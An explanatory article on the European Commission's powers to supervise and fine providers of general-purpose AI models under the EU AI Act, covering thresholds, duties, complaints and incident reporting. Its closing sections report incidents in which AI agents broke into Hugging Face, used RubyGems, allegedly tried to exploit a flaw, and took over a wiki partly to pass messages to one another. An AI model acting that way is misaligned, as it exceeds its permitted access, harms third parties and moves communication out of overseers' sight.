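# The European Commission's enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose AI models

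## The rules for general-purpose AI models and how they became enforceable

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns products that use AI, but Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large trained models on which chatbots, coding assistants and many other products run. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce that chapter against the companies that provide such models. It can demand information, test a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, carries out this enforcement.

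### Models, systems and providers

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a research note for the European Parliament, describes AI systems as machine-based systems that operate with some autonomy and generate outputs from the inputs they receive. In practice, an AI system is a product that people use, such as a chatbot, and the model is the trained component inside it. Marcelin gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of general-purpose AI models. Under the legal definition, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute reproduces beside *Annex XII* in its online edition of the Act, a general-purpose AI model must show "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be usable in many different systems.

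The rules for AI systems depend mostly on how the systems are used. Some uses are illegal, high-risk uses carry heavy obligations, others require only that people know they are dealing with AI, and the rest are largely unregulated. A general-purpose AI model has no single use, so it fits these categories poorly, and its provider has different duties. Providers of models with systemic risk have the heaviest duties. These are the most advanced models, which could cause harm on a large scale. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk when its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers).

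A provider is the company or person that develops a model, or has somebody else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means first making it available in the EU in the course of business, even for free. The rules apply wherever the provider is based, as the Future of Life Institute notes in its overview of enforcement. A provider that builds its model into its own AI system and offers that system in the EU has normally placed the model on the market too, even if it doesn't offer the model separately, according to the European Commission's questions and answers, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

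If a company in California sells access to its language model in the EU, and a firm in Lyon builds a contract-translation tool on that model, the Californian company is the provider of the model and must meet the obligations in Chapter V. The firm in Lyon is a downstream provider. Its tool is an AI system, so the rules for AI systems apply to it.

### Why the Commission supervises models

National authorities in the 27 member states enforce most of the rules for AI systems, but the Commission has "exclusive powers" over general-purpose AI models under Article 88 (reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal) and must entrust the work to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Recital 162*, part of the Act's preamble, the legislators wanted to make the best use of expertise and synergies at EU level. The likely reasoning is that few companies train the most advanced models, each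 model can reach every member state at once, and testing one takes specialists whom a small national authority would struggle to hire.

By contrast, Marcelin explains, national authorities enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and have to cooperate in cross-border cases. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and a single point of contact under the AI Act, but Marcelin reports that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27. A missing contact point does not prove that a country has no working authority, but the figure supports the central approach because it suggests that national supervision of models would have started late and unevenly.

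A drawback of exclusive powers is that no national authority can enforce Chapter V if the AI Office does not act against a provider. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems already on sale, may only ask the Commission to use its powers, and only where that is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own tasks.

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment kept the Commission's exclusive competence over models and gave the AI Office separate powers over certain AI systems, including many that a company builds on its own model.

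### What providers must do

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, sets four baseline duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model. The provider must write and keep up to date technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The AI Office and national authorities can ask to see this documentation. The provider must also give companies that intend to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own obligations.

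The third duty is to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect the reservations rightsholders use to keep their works out of text and data mining. Finally, the provider must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content, using a template from the AI Office.

Providers have to publish only that summary. They don't have to share the technical documentation until an authority asks for it, so the AI Office depends heavily on its power to request it.

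Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has systemic risk. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. Providers outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the Union under Article 54, with the same exception for open-source models. All providers must cooperate with the Commission as necessary. They may rely on a code of practice, such as the voluntary one of July 2025, to show that they meet their duties. A provider that follows neither a code nor a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance".

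For models with systemic risk, *Article 55* adds duties that concern the model's behaviour as well as its paperwork. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from developing, selling or using the model;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
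- protect the model with adequate cybersecurity.

The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for this class or learning that it will. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among the risks at issue.

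The two sets of duties require different kinds of supervision. An official can check technical documentation against the minimum contents listed in the Act's annexes. Whether a provider has done enough to reduce the risk of a cyberattack is a matter of judgement on which experts may disagree, and the provider usually knows far more about the model than the regulator does. The power to test models exists largely to help the regulator make such judgements.

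### From entry into force to enforcement

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but imposed no duties on providers of models on that date. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. Chapter V and the chapter on penalties apply a year earlier, from 2 August 2025, "with the exception of Article 101", which covers fines for providers of models and applies from the general date. The Commission's powers to investigate and to require measures, set out in Chapter IX, also apply from the general date.

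As a result, the duties were binding for a year before the Commission could compel answers or impose fines. The Future of Life Institute calls this an adjustment period for providers, but the Commission needed the time too. In an answer on what would change in August 2026, the Commission wrote that the AI Office had used the year to build the structures and skills that enforcement requires. The office had also received information from providers of the most advanced models and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about assessing and reducing systemic risks. The Commission said most of the relevant providers had signed the Code of Practice and were implementing it, though during that year the AI Office could not penalize a provider that declined to take part.

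The Commission gained formal enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It played down the difference, writing that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because its informal dialogues with providers would continue and perhaps intensify. It prefers these dialogues and regards the formal powers as an option for when they are not enough. But if a provider leaves an informal question unanswered, the Commission can now make a formal demand and impose a fine if the provider does not comply.

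Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025. In December 2026, a company can therefore be bound by the duties for a newer model but not yet for an older one that is still widely used. The later deadline matters less as providers replace their older models, but it limits what the AI Office can do in its first year of enforcement.

The Digital Omnibus did not move any of these dates. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before enforcement began, and its best-known effect was to delay the rules for high-risk AI systems. For the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and guidance, and to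 member states' slowness in setting up their authorities. These problems were less of an obstacle to enforcing the rules on models, because the Commission is the only enforcer and providers already had a code of practice to follow. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published by the legal publication Lawfare during negotiations on the amendment, noted that the delay did not directly affect the powers in Articles 91 to 93, and the final text left those articles unchanged.

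### The powers in outline

The Commission's main powers form a rough sequence. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask the provider for information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92, after consulting the European AI Board, in which each member state has one representative. The Commission can then require the provider to act under Article 93. Before any of these steps, the AI Office can choose to hold a structured dialogue with the provider.

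The sequence is only partly compulsory. For example, the Commission must evaluate a model before it can require measures against a systemic risk, but the text does not require an evaluation before a model is restricted or withdrawn. Outside this sequence, Articles 88 to 90 set out who supervises and how concerns reach the AI Office, and Article 94 protects the provider's procedural rights.

All three main articles use the word "request", but under Article 101 of the Act the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with one. It can also, without first making a request, fine a provider for breaching the relevant rules of the Act.

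| Article | What the Commission can do | What triggers it | Consequence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | Supervise and enforce Chapter V, to the exclusion of national authorities | Standing power; a market surveillance authority may ask the Commission to act | No separate penalty |
| 89 | Monitor compliance through the AI Office and receive complaints from downstream providers | Standing power; a complaint about a breach of Articles 53 to 55 | No separate penalty, but the provider has a general duty to cooperate under Article 53(3) |
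| 90 | Receive a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and decide whether to use Articles 91 to 93 | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | None at this stage: the alert asks nothing of the provider |
| 91 | Demand documentation and information | The Commission needs it to assess compliance, or the scientific panel makes a substantiated request | Fine, which can also follow incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers |
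| 92 | Test a model, directly or through independent experts, with access that can include source code | Information from Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or the AI Office is investigating systemic risks of a model in that class | Fine for failing to give access |
| 93(1)(a) | Require steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54 | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | Fine |
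| 93(1)(b) | Require measures to mitigate a risk | An evaluation under Article 92 raises serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at EU level | Fine |
| 93(1)(c) | Require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | Fine |
| 93(3) | Make a provider's commitments binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action | The provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during a structured dialogue | None for declining to offer commitments; the Commission can still use its other powers |
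| 94 | No power: this article protects the provider's procedural rights | The Commission exercises its powers against a provider | Does not arise |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intentional or negligent breach of the relevant rules, or failure to comply under Articles 91, 92 or 93 | The provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase it |

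## Which models and companies the powers reach

The Commission can use these powers only against providers of general-purpose AI models. A company counts as one if its model is general enough and has reached the EU market. Its duties depend on whether the model carries systemic risk.

### The test for a general-purpose AI model

The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model doesn't specify how to measure generality or competence. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can either generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. Computer code counts as text.

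The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much computing to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. Parameters are the numbers that are adjusted during training, and the Act's preamble treats a billion of them as a sign of generality. The Commission estimated that eight models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. It had proposed a different threshold in its public consultation, but decided that several models in its original comparison were unrepresentative because academic groups and nonprofits had trained them only for research.

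The guidelines allow exceptions to the test in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP solely to transcribe speech exceeds the compute threshold, but it is not a general-purpose AI model because it performs only one narrow task. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still covered if, exceptionally, it performs a wide range of tasks well.

The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that reads the definition more narrowly will probably have to defend its reading.

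### Estimating training compute

Providers may choose how to estimate their training compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. For many language models, the European Commission accepts a common approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The factor of six is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how the parameters should change.

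Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12), or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is above the 10^23 threshold for a general-purpose AI model but well below the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so counting all of them would give too high a figure.

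A provider can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's eight examples used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that gives about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, 10,000 of these chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

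Providers must count all the computing that contributed to a model's capabilities, including later fine-tuning, toward the systemic-risk threshold. If a company uses a model to generate 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100, unless the data is publicly accessible. Providers can leave out safety testing and failed experiments.

It can also leave out the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns through a technique called distillation. This could matter because a distilled model can gain much of its parent's ability while its own count stays low.

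### The presumption of systemic risk

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. High-impact capabilities are ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

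Neither threshold appears to have changed since the guidelines came out in July 2025. The official text as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus, has the same 10^25 figure and still links to those guidelines, which contain the 10^23 figure. The Commission can itself amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and must do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

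The two-week deadline for notifying the European Commission often falls before training ends. Companies plan large training runs and reserve computing capacity in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the provider must keep monitoring its compute, because later training can push the model over the threshold. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the provider reached it.

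### Contesting the classification

A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" for this, and the burden of proof is on the provider. The guidelines call for actual or forecast benchmark results, and strongly recommend adding details such as the model's architecture, training data and expected use of tools.

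In the Commission's view, a model that could help someone build a weapon carries systemic risk even if the provider has trained it to refuse such requests. Providers can count safeguards towards their duty to reduce the risk, but safeguards do not exempt a model from the systemic-risk class. This makes sense as a rule about supervision, since otherwise a provider could escape scrutiny of its safeguards by asserting that they work.

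Before the Commission rejects a provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. The extra duties still apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also place a model in the class by designating it, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII, which according to the Commission include the model's number of users, scalability, access to tools and capability evaluations. The model's level of autonomy can also be decisive. Designation therefore lets the Commission reach a distilled model, or a modest model with very many users, that falls below the compute threshold.

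The extra duties apply as soon as the Commission informs the provider of such a designation. The provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision at the earliest, and only for reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

However, when the Commission designates a model whose provider passed the compute threshold without notifying it, the duties apply from the date the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for that failure. The Commission has been able to make all these classification decisions since 2 August 2025, a year before it gained its other powers.

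According to the European Commission's FAQ, providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP need not notify the Commission or comply with the safety duties unless it designates their model as posing systemic risk. The statutory test is based on a model's capabilities, but below this threshold it has little practical effect until the Commission designates the model.

### Companies that modify a model

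The European Commission treats a business that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly alter the original's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

| Original model | Original training compute | A modifier becomes a provider above |
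|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | 4 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 400 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Without systemic risk, compute unknown | Modifier cannot know or estimate it | About 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| With systemic risk, compute unknown | Modifier cannot know or estimate it | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Ordinary fine-tuning falls far short of these figures. If a firm trains the 100-billion-parameter model on another 10 billion tokens, it uses about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.5% of the original compute. It would need about 667 billion tokens to reach a third of that compute. The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the criterion and that it is mainly forward-looking. A Commission spokesperson told the technology publication The Stack that businesses making small modifications "should not be unduly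 burdened".

When a modifier does become a provider, its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. If the original model has systemic risk, the new provider also takes on the safety duties and must notify the Commission.

The last two rows of the table set lower limits than the first two. They apply when the original provider has not disclosed its training compute and the modifier cannot estimate it.

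A more serious weakness is that the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how dangerous the modification is. A developer can weaken a model's safeguards with a small amount of fine-tuning. Because the one-third rule is only indicative, the Commission could argue that such a change significantly alters systemic risk, but the modifier could reply that it had relied on the published figure.

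### Providers outside the EU

The rules cover a provider outside the EU once it places a model on the EU market. The European Commission's broad list of ways to do this includes online access for developers, public downloads, cloud services, copies on a customer's own computers, and chatbots or mobile apps that contain the model. Some internal uses also count. When a company uploads its model to a repository hosted by someone else, the company is the provider, not the host.

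Such a provider must appoint its authorised representative by written mandate before it places the model on the market, according to the legal text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The AI Office can ask for a copy of the mandate and can address the representative, in addition to or instead of the provider, on any question of compliance.

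If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaching its obligations under the Act, it must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. The representative therefore gives the regulator a contact within the EU and possibly an early warning, but no control over the model, which may be hosted in California or Beijing.

Some models reach the EU only inside another firm's product. Suppose a developer in Seoul licenses its model to a company in Toronto, which builds a writing assistant and sells it in France. In the Commission's view, the model enters the EU market when the writing assistant does, and the Korean developer is the model's provider. The developer can avoid this role by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the EU. If the Toronto company sells the product in the EU anyway, it becomes the model's provider.

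The Commission bases this position on Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which says that the rules for models should also apply when a model is part of an AI system. The Future of Life Institute finds the interpretation convincing but notes that it has yet to be confirmed in practice. A provider could object that the Act's binding definition covers a company that places a model on the market, and that the Korean developer never supplied anything to the EU.

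If the developer has excluded the EU, the AI Office also faces a practical problem, because it must enforce the rules against an integrator that may know little about how the developer trained the model. The integrator may have no records of the training data and no way to change the model.

### Open-source models

The exemption for free and open-source models is narrower than the everyday use of "open" suggests. To qualify, a licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider must publish its weights, architecture and information on its use. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a licence fails if it:

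- limits the model to research or non-commercial use;
- forbids redistribution;
- requires a further licence once a product has more than a certain number of users;
- requires separate commercial licences for particular uses.

The provider may still restrict uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restrictions are proportionate and non-discriminatory.

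The provider also cannot charge for the model, directly or indirectly. It loses the exemption if the model is available only on its own paid or advertising-funded platform, or if users must hand over personal data for anything other than security. It may sell optional support or premium versions alongside the free model.

A provider that qualifies for the open-source exemption still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the model's training data, because publishing the weights reveals little about that data.

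Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the open-source exemption. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the provider cannot easily recall them. The European Commission notes that safety measures are harder to apply after an open release, so the provider may need to assess and reduce the risks beforehand.

### Older models and new versions

The later deadline of 2 August 2027 for older models can cover products that look new. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training that builds its general abilities. It treats everything the same provider later develops from that run as the same model, even if it has a new name and performs much better.

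A version released in late 2026 may therefore benefit from the transition period if it derives from a model that was on the market before August 2025. The European Commission acknowledges this, and adds that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is legally new. It chose the rule for legal certainty, because it found no good way to distinguish minor updates from major ones. But the rule favours providers that keep improving an old base model over those that train a new one.

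Providers of older models also do not have to retrain a model or make it "unlearn" material where that is impossible, where information about the training data is missing, or where retrieving that information would be disproportionately burdensome. They must disclose and justify any such case in their copyright policy and training summary.

### Which companies are covered

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it did not appear to have published one. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing last updated in October 2026, names OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and models from the French company Mistral as examples of general-purpose AI. The briefing does not specify which of them have systemic risk.

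The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) included Meta and Anthropic among the companies whose models the rules would cover. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), reported that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers, though the Commission had not released the full list. A request suggests that the AI Office believes a company is a provider, but does not establish that it is one.

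Official sources contain less information about Chinese companies. The Parliament's briefing names none among its examples, and Huxiu identifies no Chinese recipient of a request. The same legal tests apply to them as to any other provider. If DeepSeek, for example, puts a model online in the course of its business and people in the EU can download it, under the guidelines it has placed the model on the EU market. Whether the model carries systemic risk would depend on its training compute or on a designation.

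It can be unclear which models the powers reach, even for the best-known companies. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reported that in September the Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic but would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU.

### Criticism of the compute thresholds

Critics argue that training compute is a poor guide to risk and that the 10^25 threshold is out of date. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the figure reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. When the Commission explained the threshold in early 2025, it said that only a handful of companies developed models with systemic risk.

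Part of the problem is that the compute threshold is fixed, while the legal test for high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced models of the day and so gets stricter as those models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP may have been among the best in 2024 and be unremarkable now, but the law still presumes that it has systemic risk.

France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it. By April 2026, the Commission had not committed to doing so.

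The European Commission accepts that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but defends its use on practical grounds. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single number, which a provider can estimate before training starts. Test results come only later and depend on which tests the provider runs. The Commission has said it will keep looking for other criteria and may take benchmarks into account. It has also drawn on six outside reports, presented as a collection (European Commission, 2025), on subjects including safety benchmarks, a model's reach and ways to classify modified models by changes in their behaviour.

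This is a reasonable argument for using compute as a first filter, but a weaker one for keeping the current threshold. The Act lets a provider contest the classification of a model that is no longer advanced, and it lets the Commission designate a dangerous model that used little compute. Both require the AI Office to examine models one at a time. If dozens of ordinary models pass 10^25 FLOP, it will have to spend more time on notifications and rebuttals. Raising the threshold would reduce that work, but the AI Office would then have to find more of the capable low-compute models without a notification from the provider.

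## How the AI Office watches providers and what can start a case

The AI Office can look into a provider on its own initiative, but it often needs others to tell it when something has gone wrong. Companies that build on a model, national authorities, the scientific panel, whistleblowers and the providers themselves can all raise concerns with it. None of them can force it to use its powers, and only a qualified alert from the scientific panel sets a deadline for deciding whether to use them.

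### Monitoring by the AI Office

Under Article 89(1) of the AI Act, the AI Office can take the actions it needs to monitor compliance, including checking that signatories of the Code of Practice keep their commitments. It doesn't have to wait for a complaint or an incident. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who said the office would maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers while following market developments and the concerns of national regulators and citizens.

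Officials can do some of this work using only public material, such as checking which providers have published a summary of their training content. Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that by September 2026 the Commission had sought more transparency from providers that had not published one.

The evidence of compliance with most of the other duties exists only inside the company. An outsider cannot see how thoroughly a provider tested a model or how well it protects the model's weights. For these duties, the AI Office relies on what the provider tells it, voluntarily or in answer to formal requests like those the Office began sending in August 2026.

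### Complaints from downstream providers

Article 89(2) gives downstream providers the right to complain to the AI Office about the provider of a model they use. The complaint must describe the facts, identify the provisions at issue and explain why the downstream provider believes the model provider breached them. In August 2026 the AI Office opened a dedicated channel for these complaints, and the European Commission says it will treat them as confidential.

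The Future of Life Institute considers downstream providers well placed to notice breaches, because they have documentation the public never sees and know the model better than ordinary users do. For example, a firm that builds a tool for summarising medical notes might discover that the model fails on a type of document the provider said it could handle.

However, the same firm may depend on the provider for its whole product and hesitate to accuse it. Confidential treatment gives limited protection, since the details of an unusual technical fault can reveal which firm complained. Article 89 also sets no deadline for a reply and does not require the AI Office to investigate.

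### Requests from national authorities

A market surveillance authority investigating a recruitment tool, for instance, might trace a fault to the underlying model. Under Article 88(2), it can then ask the Commission to use its powers.

An overview by the Future of Life Institute, written before the July 2026 amendment, also cites Article 75(3). If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk AI system because it lacks information about the model, the AI Office must supply that information. Few authorities are likely to need this soon, because most rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or later.

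National authorities should also be able to request the scientific panel's support through the AI Office, according to the preamble to the regulation that governs the panel.

### Who cannot complain about a model

Members of the public, copyright holders, civil society groups and rival developers have no formal right to complain to the AI Office about a model. Any person or company can use the Complaint Tool that the office launched in August 2026, but only to report providers of AI systems that the office supervises. A user can report a chatbot for failing to disclose that it is an AI, but a novelist who suspects that a developer ignored her opt-out from data mining cannot use the tool, because the duty to have a copyright policy applies to the provider of the model.

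The novelist can act indirectly by complaining to the company itself, if it has signed the Code's copyright chapter. OpenAI, for example, has an online form, *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry*, for complaints that it is breaking its commitments under that chapter. She can also write to the AI Office informally, but it has no duty to respond.

A third, untested option is a complaint under Article 85, which lets anyone who suspects a breach of the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account. The Future of Life Institute notes that the article doesn't expressly limit complaints to breaches by AI systems. On that reading, a person could complain to a national authority about a model, and the authority could then ask the Commission to act. But the authority may make such a request only when it needs help with its own tasks, so a complaint about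 a model alone could easily go no further.

### Whistleblowers

People who work with a provider can use the AI Office's Whistleblower Tool to securely report possible violations involving AI models as well as AI systems. They may know things that an outside complainant could not, such as a test result that the provider left out of its documentation.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects people from retaliation when they report breaches of EU law, and Article 87 applies it to breaches of the AI Act. That protection may be of little practical use to an engineer in San Francisco whose contract is under Californian law. The main safeguard that the AI Office's whistleblower tool offers such an employee is confidentiality.

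### Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert under Article 90 if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The second ground could help the AI Office find models that fall below the compute threshold but have unusually strong capabilities.

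Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454 sets out the procedure. Under Article 18(1), at least a simple majority of the panel's members, or 31 of the 60, must support an alert. Under Article 19(2), the AI Office must then decide within two weeks whether to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or require measures. The Future of Life Institute says an alert could also lead to a fine.

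In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (2025) that the Commission planned to rely on qualified alerts from the scientific panel during the year before its full powers began. But the Commission appointed the panel only on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months of that year.

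The scientific panel's members serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity, and most work in academia. No country can have more than three nationals on the panel. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

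The Commission does not appear to have announced any qualified alert by early December 2026. Panel members have signed confidentiality declarations, so the public might not learn of one immediately. The Commission says the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. By then the AI Office knew about the best-known incidents and was in contact with the companies, so an alert would have added little except the two-week deadline. Alerts are likely to be more useful for risks the AI Office has missed.

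### Reports of serious incidents

Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". It doesn't set a specific number of days.

The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The Code also requires them to have processes and resources for handling incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025.

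It is less clear which incidents count as serious. The Act's definition covers:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Many of the incidents that worry safety researchers do not fit this list. A model may escape its test environment and enter another company's computers without injuring anyone or destroying anything. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) point out that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding. They think the Act's definition arguably leaves out the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, although OpenAI reported it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026)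 argues that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

The Commission also drafted more detailed guidance on serious incidents in 2025, but the law firm Freshfields notes that the draft applied only to high-risk AI systems, not to the separate duty for models. A provider unsure whether to report therefore has to choose between a narrow legal definition and broader guidelines that a court might not follow. A cautious company would report because of the threat of a fine, but one that expects a report to bring unwelcome questions has an argument for not reporting.

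### The incident OpenAI did not report

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) gained access to RubyGems, an online registry where programmers share software written in Ruby. The registry's operators stopped accepting new accounts for four days that month and deleted over 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). The public learned of OpenAI's role only in September, when independent security researchers published an account. They said the agents had also tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw.

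OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used the registry but said they did so to carry out "harmless tasks" and collect public information. It said it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaws.

On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* revealed that OpenAI had not reported a security incident under the AI Act. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

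It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke the law. Euractiv and Soares both say the Act required the report, though Euractiv adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. A four-day halt to new registrations is probably not an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and no one appears to have suffered physical harm. The case for a duty to report is stronger under the Commission's guidelines, especially if the researchers are right about the security flaw. The answer also depends on when OpenAI first understood what its agents had done, which is not publicly known, and on whether the duty covers models still in testing, which lawyers dispute.

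Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly, since the one incident it clearly reported, the Hugging Face breach, seems to be its most serious so far. News accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which outside researchers found that its agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki and written about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to one another. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported on 7 September that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when it arrived. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The Next Web's account is better supported because it cites a named official, but it does not show that OpenAI reported promptly.

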